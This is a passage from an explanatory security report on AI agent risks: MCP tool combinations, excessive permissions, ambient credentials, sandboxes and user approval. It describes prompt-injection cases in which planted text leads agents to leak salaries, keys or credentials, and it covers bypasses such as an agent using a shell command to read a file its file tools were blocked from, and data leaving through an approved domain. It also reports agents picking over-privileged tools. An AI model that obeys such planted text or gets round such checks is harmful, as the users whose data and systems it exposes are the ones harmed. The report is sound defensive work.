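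Invariant Labs, which offers security software for agents, says that GitHub's code had no bug and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. Claude Desktop, the host in the demonstration, by default asks the user to approve each tool call, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

GitHub also could not close the channel, as Microsoft had done with Copilot's images, because proposing changes is one of the main reasons to use the server. Invariant Labs recommends stopping the attack earlier by limiting the agent to one repository per session. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories and block any that contained secrets such as access keys. GitHub acknowledges that the scan does not stop leaks of other data, so it presumably would not have blocked the salary.

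### How common each capability is

Zhao and colleagues also counted how many public MCP tools could be part of such a path. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two online directories and a list on GitHub. A language model and human reviewers used the descriptions to pick out 5,666 tools that might bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. The researchers then had an agent run these tools and confirmed that 1,062 (8.7% of the total) could do at least one of those things.

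| Confirmed capability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

The researchers call these tools exploitable because of what they can do, even if they have no defect, so an ordinary web reader counts. The 8.7% figure is probably too low, because about 30% of the servers needed outside accounts that were hard to obtain, and others did not run reliably.

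Only two servers had all three capabilities, so a reviewer who checked each server separately for the full combination would approve nearly all of them. But agents combine servers and often have tools of their own. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the code of 157 popular open-source agent projects and found that 156 could send data or trigger actions outside the project. Most of those also had some form of approval or authorization check, but the researchers did not test whether the checks worked.

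### Whether the number of tools matters

Suppose an agent has *a* tools that bring in outside text, *b* that read private data and *c* that send data out, with no tool in more than one group. An attacker then has *a* × *b* × *c* possible three-tool paths for stealing data, so an agent with four tools of each kind has 64 paths. An agent with 30 tools that all read private data has none, and removing an agent's only sending tool eliminates every path. For harm that doesn't involve stealing data, such as a false payment, an attacker needs only a source of outside text and a tool that can carry out the action.

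Many of these paths would rarely work in practice. Zhao and colleagues tested ten of them, ten times each, in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, after setting it to run tools without approval. Nine of the ten paths leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful path worked eight times. It read a web page, then a local file, and then sent an email. The path that never worked linked a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a music collection.

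Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed more often when the tools have related functions. This seems plausible, but there is little evidence for it. A path made entirely of Microsoft 365 email tools, which are very closely related, worked only three times.

The choice of model made a larger difference. The researchers tried their best attack path with six models in up to five hosts, using three styles of planted instruction. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never leaked the file, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 did so in more than 70% of attempts. GPT-4.1 leaked it in 9 of 15 attempts in one host and never in two others, so the surrounding software matters too. The attack texts were fixed, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would handle a determined attacker. More recently, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test three newer Claude models in Claude Code's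 automatic mode, and none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that the problem is solved.

The number of tools also matters when several provide the same ability, because a check on one may not cover the others. Dai and colleagues found such overlap in 152 of their 157 projects. Willison describes a case in Antigravity where the file-reading tools were blocked from opening a credentials file, and the model used a shell command instead. A designer who removes one sending tool must check that no other tool can send the same data.

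An agent with one browser tool may need a higher risk rating than an agent with dozens of narrow tools, such as currency converters, because a browser can read mail, change settings and post messages on any site where the user is logged in. Stein found that general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run arbitrary code, made up 14.3% of published tools but 45.4% of downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, mainly because of these general-purpose tools. The percentages are rough because downloads measure installation, not use, and Stein credits each download of a package to every tool in it.

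## Permissions and inherited credentials

An agent's tools determine what it can attempt. Whether an attempt succeeds also depends on the account the tool uses, because the database, mail service or file store checks that account's permissions. Two agents with identical tools can therefore pose very different risks if their accounts have different permissions.

### One tool, two roles

Suppose a support agent has one database tool, which passes any SQL command to the company's customer database. The tool logs in under a role, meaning a database account with a set of permissions. At first the role has only the SELECT permission, so it can read records but not change them. If a planted instruction leads the agent to issue a command to delete every order, the database rejects it.

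Later, the company wants the agent to correct customers' addresses. This requires only permission to update the address column, but an administrator adds the UPDATE, INSERT and DELETE permissions. The model and the tool have not changed, but the same planted instruction would now erase the orders.

A read-only role does less to prevent theft. In the Supabase scenario described earlier, it would have stopped the agent from copying the access tokens into the support ticket, but the agent could still have read them and might have leaked them through a link or an image. A role that could read only the tickets table would have prevented the agent from reading the tokens.

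### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, calls this kind of problem "excessive agency." OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damaging actions. The definition covers the model's own mistakes as well as injections. OWASP gives three causes:

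- **Excessive functionality:** the agent has functions it does not need. For example, a developer wants the agent to read documents but installs an extension that can also modify and delete them.
- **Excessive permissions:** the tool's account has rights it does not need, like the database role after the administrator's change.
- **Excessive autonomy:** the agent can take high-impact actions, such as deleting a user's files, without anyone confirming them.

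One of OWASP's examples combines excessive functionality, excessive permissions, and excessive autonomy. A personal assistant needs to summarize incoming email, but its mail extension can also send messages. A malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could prevent this by choosing an extension that only reads mail, logging in to the mail service with read-only access, or having the user review and send each message by hand.

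If a developer removes an agent's send function but the login still permits sending, another tool that can use the same login may be able to send the email anyway. With a read-only login, the mail service rejects the email no matter which tool tries to send it. OWASP therefore recommends that the downstream system, rather than the model, decide what to allow.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language model applications to third in the 2026 list. According to ReversingLabs, a security vendor, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents and sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. Incident data counted for a quarter of each risk's ranking, and a vote by practitioners for the rest. In OWASP's (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that expert judgment and the incident record agreed most clearly on excessive agency.

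Prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's top ten because of the vote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP thinks the public count of incidents understates the risk because companies work hard to block injections. Narrow permissions would be worthwhile even if OWASP is wrong about this, because they also limit the damage from a model's ordinary errors.

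### Least privilege

The standard remedy is least privilege, the principle that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

They argued for least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of ways that privileged programs can interact. It also leaves fewer programs to audit if somebody misuses a privilege. A related principle is that a system should deny access by default and list the cases in which it allows access. If a designer forgets to list a case, users will notice the failure and report it, whereas a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

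Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program, because an agent's task changes with each request. An email agent may need to search the inbox for one request and send an invitation for the next. Fixed permissions have to cover every task the agent might receive, so they will be too broad for almost any single task.

Developers can't rely on the model to choose the weakest tool that works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that has agents choose between tools with different privileges when the weaker one is enough. The paper reports that mainstream agents commonly chose the stronger tool, and did so more often after the weaker one failed temporarily. Prompts telling them to prefer lower privileges helped only a little after such failures. Additional training reduced the problem substantially without harming the models'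 general abilities, but an injection might still override the trained preference.

Labels on tools might also help. The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach hints about a tool's effects, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use these hints. Most work on agents enforces least privilege outside the model.

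### Ambient authority

An agent can also have permissions that nobody chose to give it. A program uses ambient authority when it names only an object and an operation, and the system allows the operation because of the account the program runs under. Hardy's compiler used ambient authority when it overwrote the billing file. *Capability Myths Demolished* (2016), a summary of a 2003 paper by Miller and colleagues, describes confused deputy problems as inherent in systems with ambient authority.

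For an agent, ambient authority usually means the credentials and network access that its tools inherit from the computer they run on. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a coding agent that needs a shell, a tool for running commands, to test code. The machine stores access keys in environment variables, which are named values that any command the agent runs can read and use. A list of the agent's tools would include the shell but would not show that these keys are available through it. If a project's documentation contains an injection, the agent may run a command that sends the keys to an attacker.

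A developer's own computer poses a similar problem, because the developer is often logged in to many services. Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, can lead a coding agent to access sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

An agent can also gain permissions through a system it controls only indirectly. Goel's example is an agent that can start a company's deployment pipeline, the automated process that tests new code and puts it into use. The agent may run in an isolated environment with no important credentials, but the pipeline has the credentials to change the live product. If the agent can edit the scripts that the pipeline runs, it can in effect use those credentials. A designer assessing an agent's permissions therefore has to include the permissions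 of anything the agent can start.

### Whose credentials the agent uses

An agent can act under its own account or with the permissions of the person using it. Giving the agent its own account is simpler to set up, especially when many people share the agent, but it can give those people access they would not otherwise have.

Suppose a company runs one assistant for all its developers, and the assistant's account can read all 500 of the company's code repositories. A contractor has access to 12 of them. If the contractor asks the assistant about one of the other 488, the repository service checks the assistant's account and returns the code, without any malfunction or injection. Goel points out that an attacker who takes over a user's account gains the same reach. An attacker who plants an injection in something the assistant reads for the contractor might gain it too.

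The company could instead use on-behalf-of tokens, which are temporary credentials that let the agent act for a particular user without exceeding that user's rights. The assistant could then reach only the contractor's 12 repositories. If the token covers only the one repository the task concerns, an injection could not reach the other 11 either. OWASP recommends both that the agent act in the context of the specific user and that it have the minimum privileges necessary.

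The second limit matters because some users have very broad rights. An agent acting for a database administrator could do enormous damage without exceeding the administrator's permissions. An agent with its own account might be safer if that account has few permissions. OWASP gives the example of a shopping assistant whose account can only read a table of products. Since every customer can already see the products, sharing the account gives nobody extra access.

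Delegated credentials also make it easier to trace who asked for an action. But Goel notes that they require infrastructure for issuing and managing tokens, and that narrow tokens can complicate a workflow. Existing standards also fit agents imperfectly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, says that common login standards such as OAuth 2.0 assume predictable software and a single authenticated party.

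Checking each agent's permissions separately may not be enough if a company has several agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how the permissions of a company's different agents can combine. For example, one agent might be able to read personnel files and another to publish web pages. If the first can pass text to the second, together they can publish personnel files, although neither could alone.

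### Goel's model

Goel, who works at Microsoft, describes an agent as a tuple, or ordered list, of four parts:

*A* = (*M*, *T*, *E*, *P*)

*M* is the language model, *T* is the set of tools, *E* is the environment where the tools run, and *P* is the authority and privileges available to the agent. Risk arises when *P* exceeds what the task requires and the agent uses the excess through its tools, particularly when untrusted input influences the agent's actions. Goel assumes that the model is benign but can make mistakes or be misled, and that the surrounding systems work as designed.

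The model is informal, and Goel doesn't use it to calculate anything. It is useful mainly because it separates *P* from *T*. The administrator who added permissions to the database role changed only *P*, so a review of the tools would have missed the change. However, *E* and *P* are not independent, because the environment supplies some of the privileges. For example, moving a coding agent to a machine with no stored keys changes both.

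Goel also sorts the risks into six overlapping categories. "Capability-intent mismatch" means the agent's tools can do more than its purpose requires, which is close to OWASP's excessive functionality and permissions. "Ambient authority leakage" concerns privileges the agent gets from its environment. "Indirect secret exposure" covers secrets that leak indirectly, such as through an error log that contains an access key. The other three are lasting changes to files or settings, prompt injection, and risky combinations of tools that are harmless separately. Prompt injection fits a little awkwardly as a category, since it is also a way of exploiting the other five.

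### Goel's experiment

Goel tested four of the categories with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent had five tools, which could read a file, write a file, run a shell command, make a web request and run a pipeline. Each category had one scenario:

- **Capability-intent mismatch:** the task required only reading and writing files, but the agent could also use the shell. The mitigation was a list of permitted tools.
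- **Prompt injection:** files in a code repository contained planted instructions. The mitigation was a filter on the content.
- **Ambient authority leakage:** the environment variables contained secrets. The mitigation removed them.
- **Combined tools:** a pipeline script sent secrets out. The mitigation checked scripts against a policy.

Goel ran each scenario ten times without its mitigation and ten times with it, for 80 runs in all. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond the intended task, for example by using a privileged tool unnecessarily, accessing a secret or sending data out.

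| Scenario | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after | Change in time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-intent mismatch | 40% | 0% | 70% | 60% | +36.4 |
| Prompt injection | 90% | 50% | 100% | 100% | +3,218.6 |
| Ambient authority leakage | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | +22.7 |
| Combined tools | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | −207.9 |

Secrets leaked in every unsafe run outside the first scenario, where none leaked. The content filter was the least effective mitigation, which Goel attributes to the difficulty of distinguishing planted instructions from legitimate content that the task requires. It was also by far the slowest, because the agent kept retrying when the filter removed material. The policy check saved time by reducing exploratory tool calls.

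Each cell has only ten runs, so a single run changes its rate by ten percentage points. Unsafe runs fell from nine to five with the filter, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 14% of the time if the filter had no effect. The zeros are also uncertain, because an agent that behaved unsafely in one run out of five would have about an 11% chance of producing ten safe runs in a row.

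A bigger problem is that Goel fitted each mitigation to its scenario. If the unsafe behavior is using the shell and the mitigation removes the shell, the rate of unsafe behavior has to fall to zero. Similarly, an agent can't leak secrets from environment variables that no longer contain any. These results confirm that removing a privilege prevents its misuse, but they don't show how well a designer who hasn't seen the attack would choose which privileges to remove.

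The agent could still finish its tasks, which is the more informative result. In the third scenario, it completed all ten runs without the secrets, so it had never needed them. But Goel invented the tasks, and warns that legitimate work in larger deployments may need broader authority. Goel also tested only one model and no attacker who adapts to the mitigations, and presents the experiment as an illustration, not an estimate of how common these failures are.

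### The case against narrow permissions

Narrow permissions can stop an agent from doing useful work. A coding agent that can write to only one folder will fail when a repair requires a change in another. Someone also has to write the rules and update them as the work changes. Goel notes that errors in a policy can break a function or create a new vulnerability. Users who keep running into refusals may grant the agent every permission.

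Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, makes a broader objection in ReversingLabs' article. He argues that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own security flaws, so restricting it may leave it less capable and less secure. He also thinks nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance, because the agent generates it anew on each run. He would put more effort into detecting failures quickly and helping the system adapt.

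Better detection would help with mistakes that someone can undo, but it would help much less with a stolen customer database, because the attacker keeps the data even if the company notices within a minute. Permissions also don't require anyone to predict the agent's behavior. A read-only role blocks every deletion, whatever led the model to attempt it. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and authorization software, says in the same article that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not. He recommends credentials that reach only what the agent needs, expire quickly and can be revoked.

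Like Willison, the 2026 OWASP guidance advises developers to limit the damage from injections that succeed. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that narrow permissions can greatly reduce the harm from an injection, but acknowledges that they can make agents less useful and leaves deployers to weigh the two. The NCSC has a stricter rule that ties an agent's privileges to the source of the text it is processing.

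One possible compromise is adaptive least privilege, the Forum's term for giving an agent a permission when a task requires it and revoking it immediately afterward. Some products already let users grant one-time access to sensitive information or run an agent in a "logged out" mode without their credentials. The Forum cautions that the security of such controls depends on how carefully developers implement them.

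Adaptive permissions are least convenient for recurring tasks, and the Forum considers handling such tasks one of the main benefits of agents. Its example is an agent that updates a calendar daily from the user's inbox. Asking the user for access each morning would remove much of the benefit of automation, so the agent probably needs a standing permission. That permission could still be limited to reading mail and editing one calendar. An injected email might then get the agent to add a false meeting, but could not get it to send mail.

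## Code execution and the limits of sandboxes

A company can limit an agent to reading mail and editing one calendar because those tools behave predictably. Many agents can also run code, usually through a shell, and what a shell does depends on the command the model writes.

### Why a shell is different from other tools

A calendar tool can only add, move or delete meetings, whatever text the model passes to it, but a shell can run any program on the machine, including new ones the model writes. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) sorts a coding agent's tools by whether they read, write or execute. It considers execution the broadest category because an unrestricted command can read secrets, reach the network, install software and rewrite a project's history, all with the user's privileges. A list of the agent's tools would show all of these abilities as a single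 entry. The breadth of execution also explains the Antigravity case described earlier, in which the model used a shell command to open a file that its file-reading tools could not.

A list of approved commands is more informative than a list of tools, but it can still be misleading. A command that runs a project's tests also runs files from the project, so anyone who can change those files decides what the command does. A developer might let an agent run this command without asking because testing sounds harmless.

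Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, which limits which commands an agent can run and which files it can access. Before the agent reads any file contents, a separate model call receives only the user's request and the file names, and proposes the permissions the task will need. The host then fixes these permissions and gives each sub-agent only its share, so a sub-agent that runs tests cannot edit the source code. In 75 runs on Python repair tasks with planted instructions, the attacker's action went through 3 times, compared with 33 to 47 times under three less restrictive policies. The agent completed 68 repairs under CapScope and 68 to 72 under the other policies. The researchers still recommend a sandbox, because CapScope does not control what an approved command does once it starts.

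Running code can also cause harm without the model obeying a planted instruction. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow a command. The agent ran ordinary-looking code that loaded a file from the attacker. Rehberger reports that the attack worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the cleanup command.

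A commenter objected that this was not a classic prompt injection, and Willison agreed. The attack therefore need not contradict the 720 failed injection attempts on Claude Code mentioned earlier, because a test of whether a model obeys planted instructions could miss an attack that relies on the surrounding files.

### What running code can reach

A command run on a developer's computer can normally access the same files as the developer, including other projects and often the keys for logging in to servers and cloud services. A machine that builds software can be just as exposed. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that an injected agent with a shell can search configuration files, login keys, logs and the state of running processes for secrets. It can then upload the secrets, or publish them in an issue or comment on a public project. Blocking unknown websites would not prevent the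 agent from publishing them in this second way.

Installing a package adds other people's code to the machine, and the package can run a script as soon as it is installed. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, discusses packages that models invent. An attacker can register a name that models often make up and wait for someone to install it. One study it cites found that at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open-source models did not exist. The survey ranks coding tools by autonomy from L0 to L5. Up to L2, a developer must choose to install the package, but from L3 the agent can install it itself.

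Some companies' websites point to packages that do not exist. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a scan of 6,214 domains belonging to defense contractors and other large companies. The researchers found 8,265 files published for AI systems to read, and 120 of these pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered. They registered a few of the names and posted packages that would contact their server when run. The first response came within an hour, which shows that some machine ran the package but not whether an agent or a person chose to install it. The companies had presumably published the files in good faith, so checking who wrote them would not have helped.

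### Build pipelines

Code that an agent writes can also run outside the agent's environment with broader permissions, as in Goel's example of an agent that edits the scripts a pipeline runs. The agent may not need permission to start the pipeline, because many repositories run one automatically when somebody submits a change. Sandboxing the agent doesn't prevent this, because submitting code is the agent's job.

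By default, GitHub treats its Copilot coding agent like an outside contributor, so a person must approve the pipeline before it runs on the agent's code. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators remove this step, because waiting for approval slows testing. A project that uses the setting may need a higher risk rating even though the agent's sandbox is unchanged. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent can push to only one branch, and a person must review and merge its work.

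Sometimes the agent runs inside the pipeline, for example to review changes that strangers propose. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on real, temporary GitHub repositories. Some agents loaded instruction files from a stranger's proposed change as if the project's owner had written them. Seven of nine models followed instructions planted this way in both attacks tested, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. The researchers also measured how several restrictions affected nine attacks and five ordinary reviews.

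| Restriction | Ordinary reviews that worked (of 5) | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't leave the repository's access key on disk | 5 | 6 |
| Remove shell tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files from the proposed change | 4 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 2 |
| All three, and accept only trusted authors | 3 | 0 |

Removing the shell stopped the credential thefts but not the other five attacks. Four of those led the reviewer to overlook a flaw, and one ran up the owner's bill for using the model. The final count of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence than it appears, because all nine attacks came from outside the list of trusted authors.

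The researchers also checked whether simulated tests would have predicted the live results. Of 69 possible attack routes, 14 worked on GitHub. AgentDojo's simulation missed 10 of the 14, and two other benchmarks missed all of them, because a simulated shell has no real access keys to find. None of the three was designed for build pipelines, but a good score on them is weak evidence about this risk.

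### What a sandbox covers

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs the code inside it can reach. *SideKernel* (2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers that has two boundaries. One protects the computer from the agent, and the other controls traffic between the sandbox and other machines. The operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) enforces the limits, so they do not depend on whether the model recognizes an attack.

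A sandbox can cover only part of an agent. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says its built-in sandbox is off by default and covers shell commands and any processes they start. The agent's tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow separate permission rules. Local MCP servers also run outside it, with the user's full access. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. The settings determine whether the user, a classifier or nobody reviews that request. Users can turn off these retries or put the whole agent in a container, which is a lighter form of isolation than a virtual machine.

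These exceptions exist partly because some ordinary programs do not work in the sandbox. But because of them, describing an agent as "sandboxed" in a risk assessment is inadequate unless the designer also records what runs outside the sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly warns that protection is incomplete if code can reach a helper tool outside the sandbox or an unfiltered channel.

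### File isolation and network isolation

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. If it restricts only file access, code in the sandbox can still read the project it is working on, including any keys stored there, and send that data anywhere. It can also download malware. The documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, notes that the Copilot sandbox allows outbound connections by default, so users have to restrict network access themselves.

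If a sandbox restricts only the network, code inside it can't send data out directly. But the code can alter a file that will later run outside the sandbox with full network access, such as the script that runs when the user opens a terminal.

Reading and writing also need separate limits. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only to the project folder and a few others, but read almost the entire computer, including files that contain credentials. Unless the user blocks access to those files, keeping the credentials from being stolen depends mostly on the network restriction.

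Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine task but asked it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Defenses in the model were of little use because the instructions came from the user. Either keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach or blocking the outgoing request would have prevented the theft.

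Even a sandbox with both restrictions can leak data through an approved site, as in the Claude Cowork case mentioned earlier, where the agent ran in a virtual machine. Anthropic now treats each entry on its list of approved domains as permission to use every function available at that address. It had previously thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. It fixed the problem by inspecting requests to its service and allowing only those that carry the current session's credentials.

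### Agents that review untrusted code

Vendors often advertise agents as a way to check someone else's code for security problems. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organization, tested this use by planting text in an open-source library, and got agents to run malicious code on the user's computer. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* reports that the attack worked on Claude Code with three Claude models and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf did not have to adapt the attack to each model.

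The attack was possible because strangers had written the material under review, the agent could run commands on the user's own machine, and both products were in modes that approved commands without asking the user. The agents had their default setup, and the attack needed no plugins, MCP servers or configuration files.

This proof of concept shows that the combination is dangerous, but not how often such an attack would succeed. AI Now nevertheless recommends against any agent that takes in untrusted data and can run arbitrary code, and against such agents if they can reach security-critical systems or if people use their output for security decisions. It does not consider human approval an adequate remedy, because people under time pressure may stop paying attention. Anthropic's figures support that concern, since Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests.

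Approval can also fail when the user pays attention. Jha and colleagues point out that a command or file may change after the user approves it but before it runs. The agent may also run code without first asking for approval. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code ran a project's code before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before running the code.

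### When a disposable machine is enough

One reply to AI Now is that malicious code can do much less harm on a machine with nothing to steal or damage. Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, with restricted network access and no access to home directories or credentials, and Willison agrees. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes cloud agent products that already run each task in a separate sandbox, with its own copy of the files, so that one task cannot contaminate the next.

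The operator should delete the environment after each task because, as Jha and colleagues note, files and processes left over from one task can affect later ones. Isolation also has to cover every tool that can act, not just the shell.

Credentials are harder to exclude, because an agent may need them to call a model or submit code. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, separate containers hold these credentials and make the authenticated requests for the agent. For code repositories, Claude Code's web version uses a service outside the sandbox that checks which branch the agent is changing before adding the real credentials. An injected agent can still misuse any access these services allow. Jha and colleagues identify this as a gap in current defenses, since a sandbox can protect the computer while the agent does harm through a remote account.

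The agent's output needs checking before anything with broader permissions uses it. GitHub's system holds proposed changes until the agent has finished, then limits their type and number and removes secrets. For example, a project can allow at most three proposed code changes per run. These checks would catch an excess of junk changes or a leaked key more reliably than a subtle flaw in the code.

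Under these conditions, AI Now's advice against running any code seems too strict for a task such as testing a public library. The advice is more persuasive when the project is confidential, because the agent needs a copy to work on. A disposable machine also cannot contain an agent whose job is to change a live product. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes three tiers of access: reading only, editing and testing in a sandbox, and full access, which includes deploying software and using credentials. A disposable machine suits the middle tier.

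Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterward, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

A sandbox also doesn't make the agent's conclusions correct. In Isbarov and colleagues' tests, planted text could lead a reviewing agent to miss a security flaw without the agent running any code. If a company merges the change because the agent approved it, the flaw reaches the product even if the agent ran on an empty machine that the company deleted an hour later.

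## What makes a compromise spread or last

Deleting a compromised machine ends an attack only if nothing harmful has left it. How far an injection's effects spread and how long they last depend on amplification factors, which are properties that increase the harm from a given compromise. OWASP lists ten, some of which also make a compromise more likely. Memory does both, so a designer who counts it only under impact will underestimate its risk. The ability to take irreversible actions increases the harm but doesn't make an agent easier to inject.

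### Acting without approval

Runtime approval makes the agent pause before an action until a person allows or rejects it. The reviewer knows what they asked for, so they can catch an injection that the model missed. A user who wanted an out-of-office reply would presumably stop an agent that proposed to send a resignation letter. Approval also limits the harm, since a user who notices one odd action can stop the agent before it takes more.

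Turning approval off can make a flaw more severe. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a weakness in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that let other browser extensions make it read a user's Gmail. Manifold Security, which found the weakness, rated its severity as high by default but critical for users who let the assistant act without asking. The attack used a forged click instead of planted text, but a prompt injection would also be harder to notice when the assistant acts without asking.

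Approval protects users only if they read the request. People may stop paying close attention to what they approve, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands are probably safe.

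Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behavior it was measuring. In each session, one prompt asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command. They rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

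The testers were not risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary developers. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode as the default. But its data on real use shows a similar pattern. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Neither comparison suggests that an agent would be safe without a reviewer.

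*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed all actions without prompts. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Better prompts might have helped in those 31 cases, but not if the user had to review hundreds of prompts in a session.

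More approval requests can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who carefully reads each of five requests with one who has already approved hundreds of routine actions when a malicious one appears. By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends that developers have users confirm every operation, including reads. That advice seems practical only for agents that act rarely.

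Approving a whole plan takes fewer decisions than approving each request. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. But if the user approves a plan before the agent opens a hostile web page, the approval offers little protection unless the host restricts the agent to the plan.

Users can also watch the agent and interrupt it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users gave Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to 9% of turns, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. But users most often interrupted to give corrections or technical context (32%) or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%), so it is unclear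 how often they would notice an injection.

Some tools may use past approvals to decide what to allow in future. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than trust. A tool that relied on those approvals could grant an agent permissions that nobody had properly considered.

### Irreversible actions

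If someone can undo an action, the harm depends mainly on how soon they notice it. Overwriting a file does little harm if there is a backup, but nobody can take back an email that the recipient has read. Anthropic graded the flagged sessions on a severity scale based partly on this difference. A fully reversible change to a local file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10.

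Irreversible actions seem to be rare in ordinary use. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only before these would interrupt its user about eight times per 1,000 actions, which might keep approval fatigue low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists flagging irreversible actions as a form of oversight that goes beyond simple approval or rejection. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action.

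The 0.8% figure is an average, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where developers usually keep old versions of their work. A customer support agent that sends email all day would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. Attackers also choose which action to target, so an action rare in normal use may be common in attacks. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, warn of irreversible chains of tool calls, which checking each call separately could miss.

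### Long chains of steps

Text that an agent reads early in a task can still influence it many steps later, even if the text contains no instructions. *AgentSys* (2026) describes attacks that alter the data an agent relies on, which could cause it to copy a false account number into a later payment. Longer tasks also tend to involve more sources, which raises the chance that one is hostile.

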